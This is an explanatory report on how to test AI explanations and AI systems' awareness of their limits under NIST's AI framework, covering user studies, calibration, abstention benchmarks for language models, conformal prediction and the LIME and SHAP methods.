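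The final decision is whether to use the system. On the Playbook's *Map* page, NIST asks organisations to set a maximum level of risk above which they will not deploy a system, and to keep that decision independent of vested financial or reputational interests. It adds that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if the risks are too difficult to map. Independence is hard to achieve when a vendor selects the test, the sample and the pass mark for its own product. Fixing all three before anyone sees the results helps. Under Measure 1.1, NIST also suggests documenting the metrics that an organisation considered but did not use, which makes it harder to try several and publish only the most favourable.

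Rules for a particular industry may fill some of these gaps, and NIST encourages organisations to use them. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's advice to banks, insurers and investment firms, reports that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. The guide presents it as a way to organise work that supervisors already expect. It reduces "explainable and interpretable" to being able to explain decisions to consumers, to examiners and in adverse-action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. That is narrower than Measure 2.9. A bank could give a reason in every notice without testing whether the reasons matched its model. The guide recommends what firms should do and is not evidence of what they do.

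### The revision and the new documentation draft

NIST has announced that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework, and it plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The list does not include explainability, but the instruction could affect neighbouring provisions, such as those on diverse teams, and perhaps the advice to report error rates by demographic group.

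The Playbook still cites SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. Data Science & Engineering Experts report that new guidance replaced it in April 2026. Organisations that write a test plan now should note which version of the framework they used.

NIST is drafting a document that developers could claim to conform to. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST released this initial draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. It intends to submit the final text to the US committee that works with SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If both committees take it up, the text could become an international standard, though NIST would be only one participant in the process. Its use would remain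 voluntary.

Explainability is a small part of the draft. The default profile for models has one optional field for "Explainability and Interpretability", so a developer could leave it blank and still claim conformity. Developers who fill it in are asked to describe their efforts to make the model's outputs understandable, but not whether those efforts worked. The draft gives slightly more attention to limits. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers disclose technical constraints when they know people are likely to try a model on tasks it is ill suited to. An industry could write a stricter profile that made either field compulsory.

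The draft covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature. For tenant screening, that would leave out the software that matches applicants to court records and the software that writes the refusal letter. Either could make an explanation false even if the developer had documented the model perfectly.

SC 42 already has a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers objectives and approaches for explaining machine learning models and AI systems. A standard based on AI 300-1 would govern what developers disclose about a model rather than how they explain its outputs.

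## How can one measure whether people understand an explanation?

An organisation can check whether people understand an explanation by asking them or by testing what they can do after reading it. The two methods often give different results. Phillips and colleagues review four kinds of measure: how well people predict what the model will do, how well they perform a task with the system's help, how they rate the explanation, and how complex the model is. The last requires no participants.

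Counting is the easiest of these methods but the least direct measure of understanding. A researcher might count the rules in a list, the levels of a decision tree or the inputs that an explanation mentions. Shorter explanations are usually easier to understand, but a count does not measure whether readers know what the terms mean, which Broniatowski considers essential even for simple models. Lage and colleagues, whose experiments NIST cites, tested how complexity affects people's ability to work out a model's answers. They started from the idea that some types of complexity matter more than others, a difference that a simple count does not capture.

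### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. In its strictest form, the person works out the output by hand from the model's inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. That is possible only for simple models, so researchers more often give people explanations and see whether their predictions improve.

Hase and Bansal distinguish two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a specific change to the input. With the tenant-screening software, a forward question is whether it will accept a given applicant. A counterfactual question is whether it would still refuse an applicant if the eviction record were removed, which is closer to what the applicant wants to know.

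The result to report is the simulation gain, the improvement that explanations bring beyond what people would have learned without them. Suppose 50 people each predict the software's decisions on 20 applications and get 12 right on average, or 60%. They then study some past decisions with explanations, predict 20 new ones and get 15 right, or 75%. Another 50 people study the same past decisions without explanations and improve from 60% to 70%, because examples alone teach them something about the model. The gain is:

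(75 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 5 percentage points

Without the second group, the company would have credited the explanations with 15 points. Even the 5 points could be due to chance, because if individual improvements have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error with two groups of 50 is about 6 points. With 200 people in each group, it would be about 3 points.

Two flaws in the design can inflate the score. If participants can still see the explanation when they make a forward prediction, it may reveal the answer, since "refused because of an eviction" contains the decision. And if the model is usually right, people can predict its output by working out the right answer themselves. For example, someone who judges whether a film review is favourable will match a highly accurate classifier on most reviews without knowing how it works.

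In 2020, Hase and Bansal avoided both problems by withholding explanations during the forward test and balancing the cases between the model's right and wrong answers. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on text and tables of data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, and explanations based on prototypes, or typical examples, helped with counterfactual questions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

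Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when to distrust it. A leasing agent might know that the software rejects everyone with an eviction record, but not notice that the eviction on one applicant's record is someone else's.

### Performing a task with the system's help

Researchers can test that kind of judgement by having people make the decision with the system's advice and recording their accuracy and the time they take. In one experiment that NIST cites, Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with and without explanations from a machine.

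Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues combined this approach with simulation in a series of experiments on 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants saw models that predicted the prices of New York flats. The models gave essentially the same predictions, but they used either two or eight inputs, and their weights were either visible or hidden. Participants guessed the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

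People were best at predicting the model that had two inputs and visible weights, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the weights also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Phillips and colleagues also mention overload as a possible reason why people sometimes predicted a less transparent model more closely. A company that tested only how well people predict a model could therefore choose the design that left its staff least able to catch errors.

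In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task, in which people predicted an AI's decision about the fat content of meals, with the real task of making that decision with the AI's help. They ran two online experiments and an in-person study. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the real one. People's trust in the system and their preferences did not predict how well they performed either.

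Tests should also measure overreliance (following a system's advice when it is wrong) separately from underreliance (rejecting advice that is right), because overall accuracy on a task mixes the two. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by revealing them to participants in stages. Otherwise, researchers could attribute the benefit of a good prediction to its explanation.

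### The skin-lesion experiments

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) broke down their results this way in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures from the journal version.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An AI classifier labeled ten of each person's images correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, some saw similar images with the same label, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

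AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

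The language-model explanations led to the highest overall accuracy only because the classifier was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, adding the explanations would reduce their overall accuracy once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would give the top rank to the format that produced the most overreliance.

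The evidence for that ranking is limited. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, and the extra loss from language-model explanations when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035).

People did not seem to weigh the content of what they read. When the AI was right, language-model explanations had a more noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations that dermatologists had scored as poor. When the AI was wrong, the language-model explanations also made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

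In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing a prediction with a language-model explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant. The explanations did help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with language-model explanations and 0.08 without AI.

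Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects against bad advice. That conclusion may be too generous, because physicians who get only about one diagnosis in nine right have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer, the score would not change.

To account for the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. The students included a higher share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only on images that the AI also got right. But a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and proposed a different wrong one would also count as deferential, so the comparison does not fully separate deference from lack of skill.

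Results may also depend on when people see the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before they saw it and others afterwards. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who read language-model explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the prediction came first. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

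### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

A more direct measure of overreliance is how often people adopt a system's wrong answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from short case descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis either with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

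Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped the radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice give that argument little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the standard output. With the ranked list, however, they followed the wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. The researchers suggest that naming five options gave a false impression of completeness. All these percentages come from a handful of patients in each format.

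Errors in GPT-4's step-by-step explanations did not make radiologists less likely to follow its correct diagnoses. They followed them in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was right and in 94.0% when it was wrong. They may have been judging the diagnosis against the scan and paying less attention to the explanation.

Part of the benefit could also have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right about 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

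### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Individual experiments can produce mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. Although the average rose, 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations and 22 did no better.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given only predictions by just 0.09. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 5 points and less than 1 point.

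Even the small figure may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so the evidence does not support preferring one format in general.

Haag measured accuracy but not overreliance. An average effect on accuracy close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations helped when the AI was right and did equal damage when it was wrong. A bank or hospital would want to know which of these happened.

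*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, comparing people who had AI help with either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In studies that gave people explanations but never told them whether their answers were right, people with AI help did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

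Feedback may be what is missing. People who learn the outcome of each case can gradually notice which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies might account for the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where explanations matter most. For example, leasing staff never find out whether an applicant they refused would have paid the rent.

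It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that the field largely overlooks realistic decisions. The skin-lesion experiments also have this weakness, because participants judged a photograph without the patient's history or an examination.

### What rating scales can establish

Ratings are quick to collect and can show that readers find an explanation too long or irrelevant to their needs. Researchers validate a rating scale by checking, among other things, that its questions cover the intended subject and that people answer related questions consistently.

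People use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, to judge whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. Its developers had experts assess the questions and tested whether the answers were consistent. The XEQ scale (2024) covers a person's whole experience with an explanation system, which may include several explanations. It measures four dimensions of that experience, which are learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Its developers also consulted experts, and they ran a pilot to test whether the scores distinguished better experiences from worse ones.

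*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how well people understand the inputs an explanation will mention. A rejected borrower probably understands "income" but may not know what a lender means by "character". The questionnaire has eight items for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. It gives each input a score, which developers can use to favour understandable inputs when they build a model. A confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as the designers expected, supported two underlying factors in each version.

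Such results show that a scale measures something coherent, but people with high scores may still have misunderstood the explanation. The self-reports that Broniatowski and colleagues planned to use have the same limitation. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found the three formats about equally helpful, although they were far more likely to follow wrong advice from the ranked list. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training in the skin-lesion study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. An organisation can still use ratings to choose between two wordings if it also asks questions with right answers.

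### Clear, persuasive and false

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to its readers, and faithful if it is accurate in NIST's sense. Readers can usually judge only whether it is plausible.

In the skin-lesion experiments, GPT-4V wrote explanations for predictions made by a separate classifier. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness by comparing it with the image. An explanation could therefore get a perfect score for describing the mole accurately and still be wrong about why the classifier classified it as melanoma.

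In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but non-cancerous mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the error by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. This reason sounds sensible because asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, but it is not evidence that the classifier relied on asymmetry.

A forward simulation test can miss this kind of falsehood. Phillips and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who observed that an explanation can reproduce a closed-box model's predictions and still mislead people. Suppose the tenant-screening software refuses everyone with an eviction record and accepts everyone else, but its refusal letters give a short rental history as the reason. Of 100 applicants, 50 have eviction records. Of those 50, 45 also have short rental histories, as do 5 of the other 50. Someone who relied on the letters would predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly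 while misunderstanding how the software makes them.

A reader who believes the letters will predict that the software refuses the 50 people with short histories and accepts the other 50. The reader will be right about 45 people in each group, for a score of 90%. The false explanation passes the test because short histories and evictions usually occur together.

A counterfactual test separates them. The testers take the 45 applicants who have both an eviction record and a short rental history, and ask readers what the software would decide if each had rented for ten years and nothing else changed. Readers who believe the letters will predict 45 acceptances. The software refuses all 45 altered applications, so these readers' score falls to zero.

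The letter was probably clear but false if nearly everyone makes the same wrong prediction, and probably unclear if their predictions vary widely. The test also requires a group that reads no letter, because people may already believe that landlords care about rental history.

The company could also give another group deliberately false letters in the same style, and tell them the truth afterwards. If these readers rate the letters as highly as other readers do, and follow the software's advice as often, the company cannot use ratings or reliance to judge whether its real letters are true. It can use the counterfactual test for this, but only for the inputs that the testers think to change.

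## How can one test whether a system knows its limits?

Phillips and colleagues reviewed no tests of knowledge limits, but useful methods already existed, mostly in statistics and under other names. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces one of them, a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, to a 1970 paper.

The two cases in NIST's bird example, an apple outside the classifier's domain and a bird too blurred to identify, need different tests. A confidence threshold works better for the blurred bird than for the apple. Most classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among the categories they were trained on, so a bird classifier shown an apple has to assign all of it to bird species, and it could label a red apple a cardinal with 96% confidence.

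### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To catch the apple, developers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is. One common kind measures how far the input lies from the training examples, using the numbers by which the model represents them internally. A basic test has three steps:

1. Score a set of ordinary inputs that the developers did not use for training.
2. Choose a cut-off that lets most of them through, often 95%.
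3. Score inputs from outside the domain, and count how many the detector stops.

Both error rates matter. Suppose a landlord's tenant-screening software receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them from people whose only credit records are foreign, which the software was not designed to read. The detector stops 16 of those 20, along with 49 (5%) of the 980 ordinary applications. Staff must then check 65 applications by hand, only about a quarter of which are unusual, and four people still get a score with no sound basis.

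A different cut-off would change both numbers. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen outside input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

The choice of outside inputs affects the result at least as much as the detector does. Apples are easy to tell from the birds in the training data, bats in flight are harder, and a bird species missing from that data may be harder still. A detector that stops 99% of apples could let most of the bats through. Testers should choose inputs that users might plausibly submit, and withhold some from the developers until the test.

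### Calibration

For inputs inside the domain, a confidence threshold works only if the confidence figures are well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with weather forecasts. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

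ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases. It assigns 95% confidence to 600 of them and gets 570 right, or 95%. It assigns 85% confidence to the other 400 and gets 300 right, or 75%. The error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A system can have a low calibration error without knowing its limits. The system in this example got 870 answers right, so another system with the same answers could assign 87% confidence to every one and have a calibration error of zero. Those confidence figures would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

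The Brier score captures the difference between the two systems. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first system scores about 0.108 and the rival 0.113, so the less calibrated but more informative system does better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this score for language models answering questions with four options. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The test counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse most often on hard questions.

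### Selective prediction

The next step is to let the system abstain when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. They report coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. If the system above abstains on 200 of its 1,000 cases, its coverage is 80%.

| | Answers everything | Abstains on 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
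| Wrong answers | 130 | 40 |
| Error rate among answers | 13% | 5% |
| Right answers | 870 | 760 |

A vendor could advertise that abstention cut the error rate from 13% to 5%, but the system withheld 200 answers to do so, of which 110 were right and 90 were wrong. It still chose which answers to withhold much better than chance, since abstaining on 200 random cases would have removed only about 26 errors and left the error rate at 13%.

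Abstaining on 200 cases to avoid 90 errors is worthwhile only if an error is more than 200/90, or about 2.2, times as harmful as an abstention. The benefit also depends on who decides those cases instead. If staff decide them and get 10% wrong, the total falls from 130 errors to 60. If staff get 45% wrong, their 90 errors bring the total back to 130.

The same reasoning gives the best threshold. If an error is four times as bad as an abstention, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds one in four, or when its confidence is below 75%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated.

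Measuring the error rate and coverage (the share of cases the system answers) at only one confidence threshold can mislead, because a system can reach almost any error rate by answering only the easiest cases. A fairer test plots the error rate against coverage at many thresholds, so that a buyer can compare two systems at the same coverage. The tester should choose the final threshold on one set of cases and report results on another.

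### Conformal prediction

Instead of staying silent about the blurred bird, a system could name the few species it might be, as one of the commenters on NIST's draft suggested. Conformal prediction is a way to produce such lists with a guarantee. In its simplest form, for a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training, say 999.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
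3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new picture, list every species whose own score would be 0.85 or less, which means every species with a probability of at least 15%.

For a sharp photograph, the model might assign cardinal a probability of 97%, so the list has one name. For a blurred one, it might assign 45% to sparrow, 30% to finch, 20% to wren and 5% to everything else, so the list has three names. The system could answer when the list has one name and pass longer lists to a person.

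The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 999 earlier ones could have come in any order without changing their joint probability. Random draws from the same population satisfy this assumption. It fails when a system that identifies birds is given an image of an apple, because no list of birds will contain the right answer.

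The guarantee also applies to all lists taken together, not to the short ones separately. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pictures get a single name, 200 get several, and every longer list contains the right species. The system can then miss on 100 of the 800 single names and still reach 90% overall, though only 87.5% of the single names are right.

### Why language models guess

People ask language models about almost anything, so there is no obvious out-of-scope input like the apple. Testers can instead ask about things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and finds that their behaviour on these is a reliable proxy for how they handle real but rare ones.

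A model can also fail on an ordinary question. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

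Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says these errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

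Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p)k

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero, that is, when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. The tester sets k = t/(1 − t) so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of t. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this rule, because a model that guesses instead of abstaining would still lead the main rankings if only specialist tests penalised it.

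Scoring may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Moon followed four families of small open models through successive stages of training and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points during preference training, while accuracy barely changed. In preference training, developers train a model on which of two answers is preferable, rather than on test scores.

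### Does stating the penalty work?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents a later version of the argument. In its case study, as Moon summarises it, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

Moon's own experiment shows how easily a tester could mistake a response to a prompt's wording for caution. He gave 12 versions of the small models short factual questions with a stated threshold. Adding one line, which told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", raised abstention at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. But the models hardly responded to the threshold itself. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 point, and without it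 the stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

The models' confidence may be more reliable than their decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence barely changed as penalties rose, and that their failure to abstain did not come from worse estimates of their uncertainty. A developer can therefore try applying the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model judge in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75%, and 4% at 90%.

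To check a system that is supposed to follow a threshold, a tester can ask it the same questions at several thresholds and confirm that coverage, the share of questions it answers, never rises as the threshold does. In Moon's experiment, models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of their questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

### Tests of abstention

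Some questions have no good answer whatever the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The researchers also created new unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

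The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which included expressing doubt or asking for missing details. A second language model marked the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had also marked. No model tested did well on every set of questions. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

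The most surprising result was that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the models they were built from, and found that the training had reduced abstention by 24% on average. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

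*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, written with an automated question generator. The researchers tell each model that abstaining is better than being wrong. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for refusing every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

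Scores have risen quickly. On later leaderboards for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, and then GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

Much of that score reflects knowledge rather than restraint. If 79% of the answers are right and the net score is 67, about 12% are wrong. So of the 21 questions in every 100 that the model did not get right, it answered about 12 wrongly, or 57%. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. But a low rate does not prove that a model is useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest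 rate, at 8%.

The penalty of one point also corresponds to a threshold of only 50%, which would be too low for many medical or legal uses. Fable 5.2's answers would score about 43 with the 3-point penalty for a 75% threshold and about −30 with the 9-point penalty for a 90% threshold. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated those penalties, but a hospital still should not choose a model from the net score alone.

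An AI agent, which carries out tasks, abstains by not acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks. The two best models it tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were practically tied, and each failed at least 35 of the 251 pairs on which it compared them directly.

### When conditions change

Calibration is measured on past cases and can fail when new cases differ. Suppose the landlord's software was trained on data from years when 90% of the applicants in its top band paid their rent on time. If unemployment rises and only 80% of such applicants now pay, the software will still report 90%. Individual applications may look no different from before, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag them. The guarantee of conformal prediction no longer holds either, because the new applicants come from a different population.

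Moon measured the effect of such a change by adjusting the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applying the result to another, PopQA, which made up half of the test questions in his main experiment. At the 75% threshold, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions, but fewer than 75% of those answers were right, so it would have done better to abstain on all of them. When he adjusted confidence on PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious and the system withheld some good answers, which did less harm. A tester who had tried only one direction would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

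Averages can hide a similar failure within a single population. Suppose the software states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 predictions. It is right for 747 of the 900 applicants who have a credit file (83%) and 53 of the 100 who do not (53%). That makes 800 right answers, so the software is perfectly calibrated overall but far too confident about applicants without a credit file. Conformal prediction can fail in the same way. Its lists could contain the right answer for 93% of the larger group and 63% of the smaller one, which still averages 90% overall.

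A system's performance can vary as much across topics as across groups of people. Jackson and colleagues compared models across six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and found that three companies each had a model that ranked first in at least one field. A law firm would learn more from the law results than from the overall ranking.

The remedy is to measure calibration, error and coverage separately for each group or topic that matters, and to set separate thresholds where the results differ. This takes more data, because with only 100 applicants the 53% in the example has a margin of error of about 10 points. A stricter threshold for people without a credit file would prevent many wrong scores, but it would also send more of these applicants to staff and make them wait longer for a flat.

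After launch, the company should keep comparing the software's stated confidence with results, because the test set goes out of date. In tenant screening, it can do this only for the applicants it accepted. It therefore can't tell from its own records whether the software is overconfident about refusals unless it sometimes accepts applicants the software advised it to refuse.

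## How is explanation accuracy measured?

Researchers usually call explanation accuracy "faithfulness" or "fidelity." A tester can check whether a classifier named the right bird by looking at the bird, but has no record of why the classifier chose that name. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the explanation with something observable, such as how the output changes when part of the input is changed. The right comparison depends on how the explanation was produced.

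### Four common kinds of explanation

LIME rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested it on classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive. To explain one verdict, LIME works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the review with random words missing.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
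3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, a weighted sum of a few words, to the results.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME chooses them to make this error as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. For images, LIME hides patches instead of words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding patches could not explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because it is sepia. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model is highly irregular even near the case being explained.

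Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on a rule called the Shapley value. Starting from a baseline, the inputs join one at a time, and an input's score is the average amount it adds over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

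Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output into a sum of input scores that meets three conditions. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the model's output. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, that input's score must not fall.

SHAP software has to approximate Shapley values. Twenty inputs can be combined in more than a million ways, so the software samples the combinations. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, often treating the inputs as independent. In tenant screening, the model could end up scoring a 19-year-old with a 30-year rental history.

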